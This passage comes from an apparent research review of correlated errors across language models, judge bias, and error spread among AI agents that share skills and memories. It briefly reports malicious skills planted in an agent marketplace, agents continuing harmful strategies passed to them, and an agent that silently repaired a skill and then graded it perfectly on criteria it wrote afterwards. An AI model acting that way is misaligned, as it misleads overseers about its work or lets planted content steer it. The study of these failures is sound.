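In their model, firms see a noisy estimate of each applicant's true value. Each firm makes offers to applicants whose estimates exceed a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills the openings. Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, so anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm, and everyone who is hired gets their first choice.

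When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one of many estimates to exceed the cutoff, so the cutoff has to be higher. Many applicants then get offers from only some firms and end up at one they like less. On average, applicants do better under monoculture.

Firms do worse under monoculture than when they evaluate applicants independently. With many independent evaluations, an applicant's success depends on the highest one. If very large errors are rare enough, every applicant's highest error is about the same size, so true value decides who is hired. Firms in a large market then hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's evaluation is poor. Under monoculture, one shared error can keep a strong applicant out of every firm, and adding more firms doesn't help.

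Strong applicants therefore face a trade-off between a nearly certain job and a better chance of their favourite one. Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending more applications. This could be fairer to people who can't afford many, but someone the algorithm misjudges can't make up for it by applying to more places.

The objection is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but many decisions have no fixed number of places. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan need not lend the money to another applicant. If ten AI agents accept the same faulty skill file, nobody else benefits from the mistake. Peng and Garg also leave out biases against particular groups, which a shared model could spread to every employer.

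*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical assessment, also doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It gives more weight to the objection that using one algorithm loses information that a variety of algorithms would provide.

### How often language models share wrong answers

These theories compare a single shared algorithm with fully independent judgements. Firms that use different language models might be close to either extreme, depending on how much the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured that overlap with three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

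| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

The chance figures treat all wrong answers as equally tempting, so some of the excess may come from questions that contain an obvious trap.

More accurate models shared more errors even when they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2 points for having the same developer. On Hugging Face, having the same developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy, at about 7 points each.

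A buyer can't always tell which models are alike from their makers' names. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them.

### A simulated job market

The same researchers used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and excluded the other 75%. Using different models therefore prevented much of the exclusion, but far from all of it. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

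The second simulation matched 60 applicants to 30 firms with one opening each, so half the applicants found a job in every condition. As Peng and Garg had predicted, applicants got jobs at firms they liked better when all firms used the same model. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

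The results for firms were less favourable to variety. Firms most reliably hired the strongest applicants, as measured by people's ratings of the résumés, when they used the latest model from each developer. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but they were also more accurate. Among the conditions with language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Variety therefore has value, but replacing a good model with a poor one for the sake of variety can do more harm than good.

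### Judges that reward their own mistakes

Shared errors also matter when one model grades another. In the leaderboard data, the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. A wrong answer counted as right if the judge had chosen it too. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because right answers were marked wrong on any question the judge had got wrong.

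Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges assessed written answers without an answer key. Nine judges graded 39 models on questions for which the researchers had separately measured every model's accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

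More generally, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After adjusting for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Choosing a judge from another company may not remove this bias, because it depends on how similar the models are and not only on who made them.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how similar each one was to the models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

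They also found that a model learned more from another model's labels when the two made different mistakes, since labels that repeat a model's own mistakes can't correct them. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

### Measurements on newer models

Both studies used old models. The latest ones in the simulated job market date from 2024, and Goel and colleagues' judges, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, belong to the same generation. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge chose the better response in each pair. The table shows results for 400 pairs, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors.

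| Judges | Average accuracy | r | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |

The three judges in the first row come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six leading models, sharing a developer made almost no difference to r, which was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

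Each judge in the first row was wrong on only about 32 pairs, so r is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the reference answers could also have raised r. If the reference were wrong on ten pairs, three good judges would all seem to err on the same ten. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by how the small models did, left the correlation among leading models on these pairs unchanged, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause. On a second set of 300 pairs, the judges in the first row were right 71% of the time on average, r was 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

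Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a more demanding baseline. They compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, and for each question used the other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still shared modestly more wrong answers than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Tempting wrong answers therefore explain some, but not all, of the agreement that simpler measures find.

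Studies of particular tasks from 2026 also found shared errors:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, and it was not clearly higher within a model family.

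Together with the results on leading judges, this suggests that the number of suppliers is a poor measure of independence. Comparing the models' mistakes on the task in question is safer.

Later stages of training may be one cause of shared decisions, as the results on preference optimization suggested. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models released in 2025 or later, each in two versions. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the post-trained version had also learned to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The models chose between pairs of applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The ten base versions unanimously excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the ten post-trained versions unanimously excluded 17.3%.

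Much of this agreement probably reflected better judgement, since post-trained models paid more attention to skills and qualifications. But they were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the share of applicants excluded by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. By contrast, when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models some extra training as judges, their correlation fell slightly, from r = 0.17 to 0.15. This training was much lighter than the full post-training of a commercial model, so the two results need not conflict.

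### How far training can reduce shared failures

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how a developer could use one set of training data to train k models that are each accurate and that rarely all misjudge the same person. Let q be the probability that a single training run produces a model that misjudges a particular applicant. If each model had its own independent data, all k would misjudge that applicant with probability qᵏ, which is 0.8% for three models and a q of 20%. They asked how close a developer could get to qᵏ without collecting k sets of data.

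Whether training more models helps depends on why a model fails. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in a thousand applicants, and the training data contain 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from this group. If so, every model may learn to reject its members, and training more models on the same data won't help. To reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, the developer needs data on about 4,600 people. Reducing it to 0.1% requires about 6,900.

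Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, bringing the probability that all k models fail down to γ can require the amount of data to grow in proportion to log(1/γ). This is a worst-case result and may not hold for every task, but it means that no training method can reliably recover information that the data lack.

The prospects are better when failure depends on chance during training, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting point. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can then give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are *pointwise replicable*. With the same random numbers but two different samples of data, such a method gives the same answer about any particular person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Mistakes therefore depend mostly on the random numbers, which the developer can change for each model.

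If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of data, the chance that all k models fail is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001, the bound for three models is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, and it holds for at least 99% of possible data sets. A single model would fail 10% of the time. However, replicability requires a great deal of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend this approach only to developers who need replicability for other reasons. For a moderate number of models, giving each one its own sample takes less data.

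A developer who can't collect more data can train two models on separate random halves of the existing data. Cohen and colleagues apply an earlier theorem that guarantees a lower rate of joint failure for these two models than the usual worst-case error rate for one model trained on all the data. Each of the two models may be less accurate alone, so splitting makes sense only if joint failure is the main concern. The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and that a perfect rule is among those the method can learn.

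Many companies start from the same pretrained model and train it further on their own data, which adds another source of shared failure. Suppose half of the available base models lead to a 35% chance of misjudging a certain applicant after further training, and the other half to a 5% chance. The average is 20%. If three companies choose their base models independently, all three misjudge the applicant 0.8% of the time. If they all start from the same one, this rises to (0.35³ + 0.05³)/2, or about 2.2%, even if each company's own data are independent. If a base model has an error that further training can't correct, every model built on it will have that error.

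## What happens when AI agents share skills and memories

Two agents that run different models can still share an error if one writes it down and the other reads it. Correct lessons spread the same way, and experiments have found large gains from sharing as well as losses.

### How a copied error becomes a fresh finding

Agents that learn from stored lessons repeat a cycle. With the calendar agents, it might go like this:

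1. An agent makes a trial booking with procedure A and reads back what the service stored. An error can enter here if the agent misreads the result.
2. The agent writes a lesson, "A works". The lesson is shorter than the record of the test, so the agent has to leave things out. If it omits the date or the version of the service, later readers can't tell when the lesson has expired.
3. The agent stores the lesson. Some systems first run an automatic test on a new lesson or ask another model to judge it, and others store it unchecked, as Badhe, Shah and colleagues describe in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026). Outsiders can also plant bad lessons. Jiang and colleagues report that nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into one agent marketplace.
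4. A second agent retrieves the lesson and books a meeting with A. If A has stopped working, the agent has now copied an error.
5. The service accepts the booking without an error message, so the second agent records a success: "Booked with A, no problems."

The memory now holds two entries in favour of A, but both come from the same test. The second entry has a later date, so an agent that prefers recent lessons will trust it more, although its evidence is just as old. After nine such copies there are ten entries for A. If the provider then switches to B and one agent tests again, the memory will hold one entry for B and ten for A, and an agent that goes by the number of entries will stay with A.

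Le found a similar effect in his simulation of people who can consult an AI model. When the model gave each answer as often as it appeared in the training text, 12% of the text had to come from people who had found out the facts for themselves. When the model always gave the majority answer, the figure rose to 32%, because the model kept giving an outdated answer until new statements outnumbered the old ones. The average payoff at equilibrium was the same in both cases.

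### What agents gain from skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of language model and agent software on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each combination attempted every task with and without skills that people had selected for that task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points, and some weaker models with skills did better than stronger ones without them.

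The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics, where the models probably knew more of the procedures already. Short skills helped far more than exhaustive ones. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by at most 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed, and others replaced a better approach the agent would have taken without them.

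These agents were copying from people who already knew how to do the work. Li and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skills before attempting each task. Those combinations had pass rates 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they had with no skills. Some of the self-written skills were confidently wrong, but the agents also spent effort writing them and sometimes never opened them. The survey by Jiang and colleagues cited a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, from an earlier version of the benchmark. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the tasks have changed between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

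Real agents often have to find the right skill before they can use it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the gains from selected skills shrank when agents had to choose which ones to load, and shrank further when the researchers added distracting skills from a collection of 34,000.

### Skills from successful and failed runs

An agent that writes a skill before attempting a task has no new evidence to put in it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead turned records of earlier runs into skills and varied how many of those runs had succeeded. The table shows how often agents then completed tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a command-line benchmark.

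| Source of the skill | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 59% | 50% |
| Five successful runs | 75% | 79% |
| Three successful and two failed runs | 78% | 75% |
| Five failed runs | 52% | 48% |

The pattern was the same on two other sets of tasks. In all six comparisons, skills from successful runs raised the success rate and skills from failed runs lowered it, by 2 to 11 points. The researchers seem to have tested the skills on the same tasks that the runs came from, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

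Skills also worked better when their author was told which runs had failed. With skills based on three successful and two failed runs, Gemini completed 75% of the tasks if the author was told and 40% if it was not, fewer than it completed with no skill. So AI-written skills can help a great deal, but their value seems to depend on somebody checking the results they are based on.

The researchers compared 528 sets of runs in detail, using a language model to classify what happened in each. In 66% of cases, skills worked mainly by giving the agent a procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. They supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures in setting up the computing environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. But in 10% of the runs with skills, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the guidance, for instance by following a skill whose assumptions no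 longer held.

Condensing the records into skills also helped. Agents given the cleaned-up records had a success rate 6 points lower than agents given skills made from the same records. They ran out of time more often, probably because the records were full of detours and failed attempts.

Agents didn't need exactly the right skill to succeed. When the number of available skills grew from five to a hundred, the share of skills used that belonged to the task fell from 30% to 3%, but the agents' success rate rose slightly, from 36% to 39%. Related skills may have helped enough, or these tasks may have depended little on skills.

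### Reusing an error and reproducing it

*More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes two ways a mistaken lesson can keep doing harm. An agent *reuses* an error when it retrieves the same faulty entry again. It *reproduces* the error when it acts on the entry and then derives a new lesson with the same mistake from the record of what it did. Deleting the original entry stops the reuse but leaves the new lesson and the record from which the agent might derive the mistake again.

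The researchers gave three open-weight models ten rounds of practice in text-based versions of housework, online shopping and school science. After each round, they tested the models on tasks the models had not practiced. The table shows the success rate after the last round, averaged over the nine combinations of model and setting.

| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
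| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons derived from past runs | 49% |
| Both lessons and records of past runs | 49% |
| Records of past runs | 54% |
| Records, from which it wrote temporary guidance when useful | 60% |

Despite the paper's title, agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations. But on average they did worse than agents that kept only the records such lessons came from. In a more direct comparison, the researchers had the best system store its temporary guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. Success fell by 3 to 28 points in all four combinations they tried.

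The evidence that reproduction causes these losses is weaker. The researchers flagged a lesson if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six comparisons, lessons that descended from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged. But agents may retrieve some lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern without any inherited error.

In a separate test, one of the models attempted 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It completed 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills (about five more tasks) and 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule (about one fewer). Wrong skills could do much more harm, relative to the gain from correct ones, where a mistake does lasting damage or many agents make it together.

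All these agents learned only from their own experience. If they had shared a memory, the other agents would have had access to any error that one agent reproduced.

### Teams that share their work

In *Learning to Share*, Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) had three teams of agents work on the same task in parallel, either separately or with access to each other's intermediate results in a common memory. A language model then chose the final answer from the three teams' answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools.

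| What the teams shared | AssistantBench score | Average time | GAIA score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 1,389 s | 47.9% | 1,005 s |
| Every step | 23.0% | 784 s | 44.2% | 967 s |
| Steps chosen by an untrained model | 25.7% | 856 s | 45.8% | 853 s |
| Steps chosen by a trained model | 26.7% | 882 s | 49.1% | 792 s |

Sharing everything saved time but lowered accuracy, while letting a small trained model choose what to share saved time and slightly raised accuracy. Training rewarded the model when the group answered correctly, with a bonus for each stored step that an agent had used in a successful run. The model still let through 85% of all steps, so leaving out a small part of the material may be enough to avoid the loss of accuracy.

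With GPT-5.1, the differences in accuracy are small. The best system correctly answered only about two more of GAIA's 165 questions than teams that shared nothing. With the weaker Qwen3-32B, selective sharing raised scores by 5.6 points on both sets. The time savings are clearer, and they came from teams not repeating each other's searches.

The system erased the shared memory after each task, so lessons had no time to become outdated. The scores also don't show whether the teams' errors became more correlated. If they did, the gains from sharing outweighed any harm this caused.

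Agents can pass each other strategies as well as facts. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents that rarely start a harmful strategy themselves will often continue one handed to them. The paper did not show such a strategy spreading through a population by itself.

### Whether Rogers' premises hold

Rogers' paradox requires that testing takes effort and that lessons become outdated. It also requires that an agent gains the same from testing however many others copy, and that agents move toward whichever way of learning benefits them more.

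Finding things out takes AI agents effort. On AssistantBench, selective sharing cut the running time of the GPT-5.1 teams by more than a third. But the effort varies enormously, since a trial booking might take seconds while testing a new way of training a model could take days. Copiers in the calendar example are wrong 40% of the time at equilibrium because testing a procedure subtracts 4 points from the 10 that a working one earns. If testing subtracted only 0.2 points, agents would copy only where a copied procedure worked at least 98% of the time, and the paradox would hardly matter.

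Whether lessons go stale depends on their subject. A skill for solving a type of equation may never expire. But Badhe and colleagues point out that the routines agents need depend on software and company conventions, which change faster than developers retrain models. This is a reason to keep such routines in skill files, which are easy to edit, but somebody still has to notice when one is out of date.

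The premise that copying doesn't change the payoff of testing could fail, because a skill can contain instructions for running a test as well as the result of one. A shared skill that made testing easier would raise the average payoff, as a less crowded test server would in the calendar example. Skills don't seem to have this effect automatically. In the runs that Jiang, Huang and colleagues classified, 12.5% of cases without skills and 11.7% of cases with them were failures in which the agent had inspected its solution without running it.

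### What might push agents toward copying

In Rogers' model, natural selection makes the more rewarding way of learning more common. AI agents have no offspring, so something else would have to spread it among them.

Limits on time or computing could discourage agents from testing information against the world. The best system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* decides whether to write new guidance or reuse old records by comparing their past success rates, after subtracting a penalty for the extra model call that writing requires. When the researchers raised this penalty from a twentieth of the value of a success to a fifth or more, the agent wrote guidance less often and succeeded less often. A similar rule would also discourage tests against the world if they took extra calls, though writing guidance is not itself such a test.

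Training might also make agents test less and copy more. If developers reward each agent only for its own completed tasks, an agent gains little from a test that mainly helps others. Fioresi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rewarding the group's success during training. No published experiment seems to have examined whether training on individual reward has this effect.

Agents may also copy without gaining from it. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched a grid for a high-scoring spot and could see their neighbours' guesses. Language models copied more than people or any of the other algorithms, and their copying was the least related to payoff. By the fifteenth round, their guesses were two or three cells apart on average, compared with ten for people. Some of this may not be copying, since the researchers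 counted any guess close to a neighbour's previous one as copying, and agents running the same model tended to start in the same place.

In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of short-lived agents that had left notes for each other on a public wiki. Simple copying rules reproduced most of the patterns in the agents' behavior, and whoever wrote first set the convention for those who came later. If agents copy out of habit, they won't go back to testing when copying stops helping. The population could then copy more than at Rogers' equilibrium and do worse than if nobody copied.

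### When an operator decides who tests

A company that runs all its agents can decide how many of them test. At Rogers' equilibrium, about 94 of the hundred calendar agents copy, and the average payoff is 6 points. If the company had 37 or 38 agents test each week and the others copy a random agent from the week before, the average would be about 7.25 points, the highest possible with this kind of copying.

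Agents with a shared memory can do much better. If one agent tests at the start of each week and posts the result for the other 99, the average payoff is 10 − 0.04 = 9.96 points.

But all hundred agents now depend on that test. If it gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, they will all be wrong in the same weeks, about one in twenty. The average payoff would still be 9.46 points, far above the 6 points at Rogers' equilibrium. An operator can therefore avoid Rogers' paradox and still have completely correlated errors.

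Nobody can assign tests in this way for all publicly available skills. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public and commercial collections in 2026, up from 37,000 in January, though some appear in more than one collection. Each user decides whether to test a downloaded skill, and has little reason to test it if others probably have.

### Reliability as copying spreads

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of AI agents that copy stored lessons in a changing environment and measured how often the population is right. Collins and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues studied the question only in simulations with simple rules. The grid experiment used real language models, but it recorded and did not control how much they copied.

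Le trained language models partly on their predecessors' text. His experiment comes closest because he varied both the share of up-to-date text and the chance that each fictional person moved to another city. The table shows how often models named the right city. In the three middle columns, each model's training started from its predecessor's weights.

| Chance that a person moves | 10% up-to-date text | 30% | 50% | Only up-to-date text |
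|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 65% | 81% | 55% |
| 10% | 24% | 50% | 68% | 53% |
| 40% | 9% | 28% | 46% | 53% |

When nobody moved, the models with half their text up to date did much better than models trained only on up-to-date text, because they also kept what earlier generations had learned. When 40% of people moved between generations, keeping that knowledge left these models with many outdated answers, and they did worse. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights became less accurate in every row as the copied share of the text rose from 50% to 90%.

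This supports two of Rogers' claims, that copying is valuable while the world is stable and that a population that mostly copies becomes unreliable when the world changes. However, the total amount of text was fixed, so models with more copied text saw less new information. The models also could not test what they had learned, whereas an agent that reads a lesson can often try it before relying on it.

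### Where the paradox applies

Rogers' paradox best describes separately run agents that share a long-lived store of lessons about things that change. Each operator pays the full cost of its own tests, although much of the benefit goes to others, and a wrong lesson causes no visible failure. Public collections of skills for using online services fit this description closely. Even there, the average payoff may stay above that of individual learning, because some operators can test more easily than others.

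The paradox does not apply to teams whose shared memory lasts for a single task, or to skills for procedures that never change. It also does not hold where agents copy critically and can recognise a bad lesson, or where lessons make testing easier.

A company that assigns and pays for tests also avoids the paradox, but the paradox could return if the company gives each agent a budget and lets the agent choose whether to test. As long as enough others are testing, the agents that skip tests will complete nearly as much work for less money. A manager who compares agents one at a time would then have reason to make the rest skip tests too.

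## Checking copied lessons: when, by whom and at whose cost

Agents can gain by leaving tests to others, so anyone who runs a shared store of lessons has to decide who will check for bad ones, when, and with whose resources. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that the field deals more with accumulating and retrieving stored material than with governing or repairing it.

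An operator could test lessons before agents adopt them, record where each lesson came from, set expiry dates to match the rate of change, or ensure there are enough checkers by reserving or paying them. Researchers have tried the first two measures on running agents. The case for the other two rests mostly on theory.

### Verification and second opinions

Independent verification tests a lesson in a way that avoids its source's errors. It differs from a *second opinion*, which is another agent's judgement of the lesson, usually based on the same evidence. If a skill file tells calendar agents to use procedure A, an agent that reads the file, consults the manual and agrees has given a second opinion. An agent that makes a trial booking with it and checks who received an invitation has verified the lesson.

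A second opinion can catch a mistake in reasoning and takes less effort than a trial booking. But it adds no new evidence about the calendar service, so it can't show that the manual is out of date.

A check can also be only partly independent. A trial booking avoids the manual's errors, but if every agent runs a model that misreads the service's reply, a second trial will produce the same mistake.

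### Checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose one check misses 20% of bad lessons. If three checks miss lessons independently, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the checkers are copies of one model, and every copy misses the same 10% of bad lessons. One check still misses 20%: that 10% plus a ninth of the remaining 90%. Three checks miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

| Number of checks | Bad lessons missed if misses are independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
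|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After the second check, adding more copies has almost no effect. Adding one test of a different kind would cut the 10.1% to 2%, assuming it also misses 20% of bad lessons but does so independently of the copies.

The percentages in this example are invented, but models do have trouble detecting their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. Model judges also tend to favour models whose errors resemble theirs, so using a different brand of model as the checker may not be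 enough.

### Testing a lesson before adopting it

The most direct approach is to test a lesson and store it only if it works. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) attached testable criteria to each skill, such as when it applies and which steps an agent must take. If an agent met the criteria but failed its task, or succeeded without meeting them, a language model proposed a revision. The system accepted it only if the new criteria matched the outcomes of past runs at least as well as the old ones.

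On simulated household tasks, agents with this system succeeded 95.3% of the time. Without the comparison against past runs, the system accepted 46 revisions instead of 10, and the success rate was 75.0%. When the system added skills but never revised any, the success rate was 68.8%, below the 73.4% for a library that never changed.

These gaps overstate how much checking helps an agent that is already trained, because the model was learning while the library changed. When the researchers held the trained model fixed and replaced the initial library with the final one, success rose from 89.0% to 95.3%.

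*VeriSkill* (2026) found a similar benefit for skills in writing programs that a proof checker can verify. Skipping the stage that tested and revised new lessons cut the pass rate from 57.3% to 36.0%. Because that stage also improved the lessons, testing alone may account for only part of the drop.

A strict initial test may matter less if agents keep checking skills as they use them. In *FlowEvo* (2026), removing the requirement that a skill come from a successful run lowered success from 85.6% to 84.1%. Reversing a fifth of the pass and fail labels lowered it to 83.8%. Neither drop was statistically significant, because later comparisons of runs with and without a skill caught many of the bad ones. Like critical copying, this later checking works only if bad skills produce visible failures. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also warns that judging skills by their usefulness takes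 little effort but may let harmful ones in before enough evidence accumulates.

Testing before adoption can fail in several ways:

- **The tests may cover only what the author already had in mind.** *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 programs that agents had written to check solutions, all with restrictions that the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agent's own tests used only solutions that the restriction allowed. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.
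- **The tester may repair what it is testing.** *AEVAL* (2026) describes an agent that ran a skill, hit a missing configuration entry, silently fixed the skill and then gave it a perfect grade. The agent had written the grading criteria itself after seeing the corrected output.
- **Lessons that work alone may fail together.** In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed a test on their own, but every pair interfered when a model had to use both in one call. Training had built these skills into the models' weights, so written skills may combine better.
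- **A test that runs may still miss a lesson's weakness.** *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) found that running new skills caught the broken ones but let in plausible skills that contributed little. Results were 11.5 points better when a teacher also reviewed the skills.

Agents can also find a fault and fail to repair it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, about 93% of the errors that agents reported were real, but the agents missed many others and repaired only 49% of the faulty solutions they had correctly identified.

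Most of the work in checking a lesson is the test itself. If every agent tested a lesson before adopting it, copying would save nothing. Testing it once, when it enters the store, spreads that work across all the agents that use it, but they then all depend on a single test.

### Thirty endorsements with one origin

After one trial booking and some weeks of copying, the shared memory might hold thirty entries in favour of procedure A. If each entry linked to its source, a reader could trace all thirty to the same booking and count them as one piece of evidence. This record of where information came from is called *provenance*.

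He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give an exact rule. Trace each claim back to its root sources, such as the log of a trial booking or a user's message. If R(u) and R(v) are the sets of accepted roots for claims u and v, the two claims count as independent only if neither set is empty and

R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

so that they have no root in common. If a second agent makes its own trial booking, A then has two independent endorsements. An entry that summarises both bookings shares a root with each, so it doesn't count as a third.

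He and Yu tested a program that applies this rule and related ones on 24 hand-written cases. It blocked or qualified all 19 unsupported statements and let through all five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsupported statements. The test used no language model, so it shows that the program follows its rules, not that agents would record their sources correctly.

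Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested running agents in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents shared a memory for six rounds, and a separate agent then answered a question using only that memory. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so they knew which sources were copies. They used four models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim at least 97% of the time, whichever model it ran.

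The table shows how often the answering agent repeated a false claim when agents received both the claim and a copy of it.

| Rule for admitting claims to the memory | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with an official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Require two sources, merging near-identical texts | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require two sources, merging texts with the same meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
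| Require a source with an official label | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources, with perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers tried merging by meaning and perfect knowledge of copying on only two of the models.

Cautious rules also reject true claims. Across all the scenarios, the rule that merged near-identical texts admitted between 12% and 31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of true ones. Many true claims have a single source, so a rule that requires two will reject them.

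Even a rule with perfect knowledge of copying did not separate true claims from false ones. When the second source was independent, the rule admitted 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Provenance shows how much evidence there is, but somebody still has to test whether the evidence is right. For example, two trial bookings have separate origins even if the same model misread both.

In these scenarios, copying increased agreement more than it added new errors. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the number of claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per scenario, but the total number of false claims in memory fell only from 28 to 27. The extra agreement would matter most to a reader that counts entries.

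Keeping provenance records takes storage and discipline. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes provenance for agent memory as underdeveloped. It recommends recording each item's source, when it was written, its later changes and uses, and anything that has since invalidated it.

### Expiry dates

A test shows only that a lesson worked when somebody tested it, so a lesson about something that changes should expire. How soon it should expire depends on how fast that thing changes, how much effort a test takes and how many agents rely on the result.

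Suppose a calendar agent stores the result of its own trial booking and tests again every T weeks. Let C be the cost of a test, b the value of a working procedure and s the weekly chance of a switch. Each week of age reduces the lesson's expected value by roughly bs, so the average loss from outdated information is about bs(T − 1)/2 a week. Testing costs C/T a week. The sum of the two is smallest when

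T ≈ √(2C / (bs))

With C = 4, b = 10 and s = 0.1, T is about 2.8. Testing every three weeks is indeed best, and earns the agent about 7.7 points a week, compared with 6 for testing every week. If the provider switched procedures only one week in a hundred, the best interval would be nine weeks. So when the world changes ten times more slowly, a lesson should last only about three times as long before it expires.

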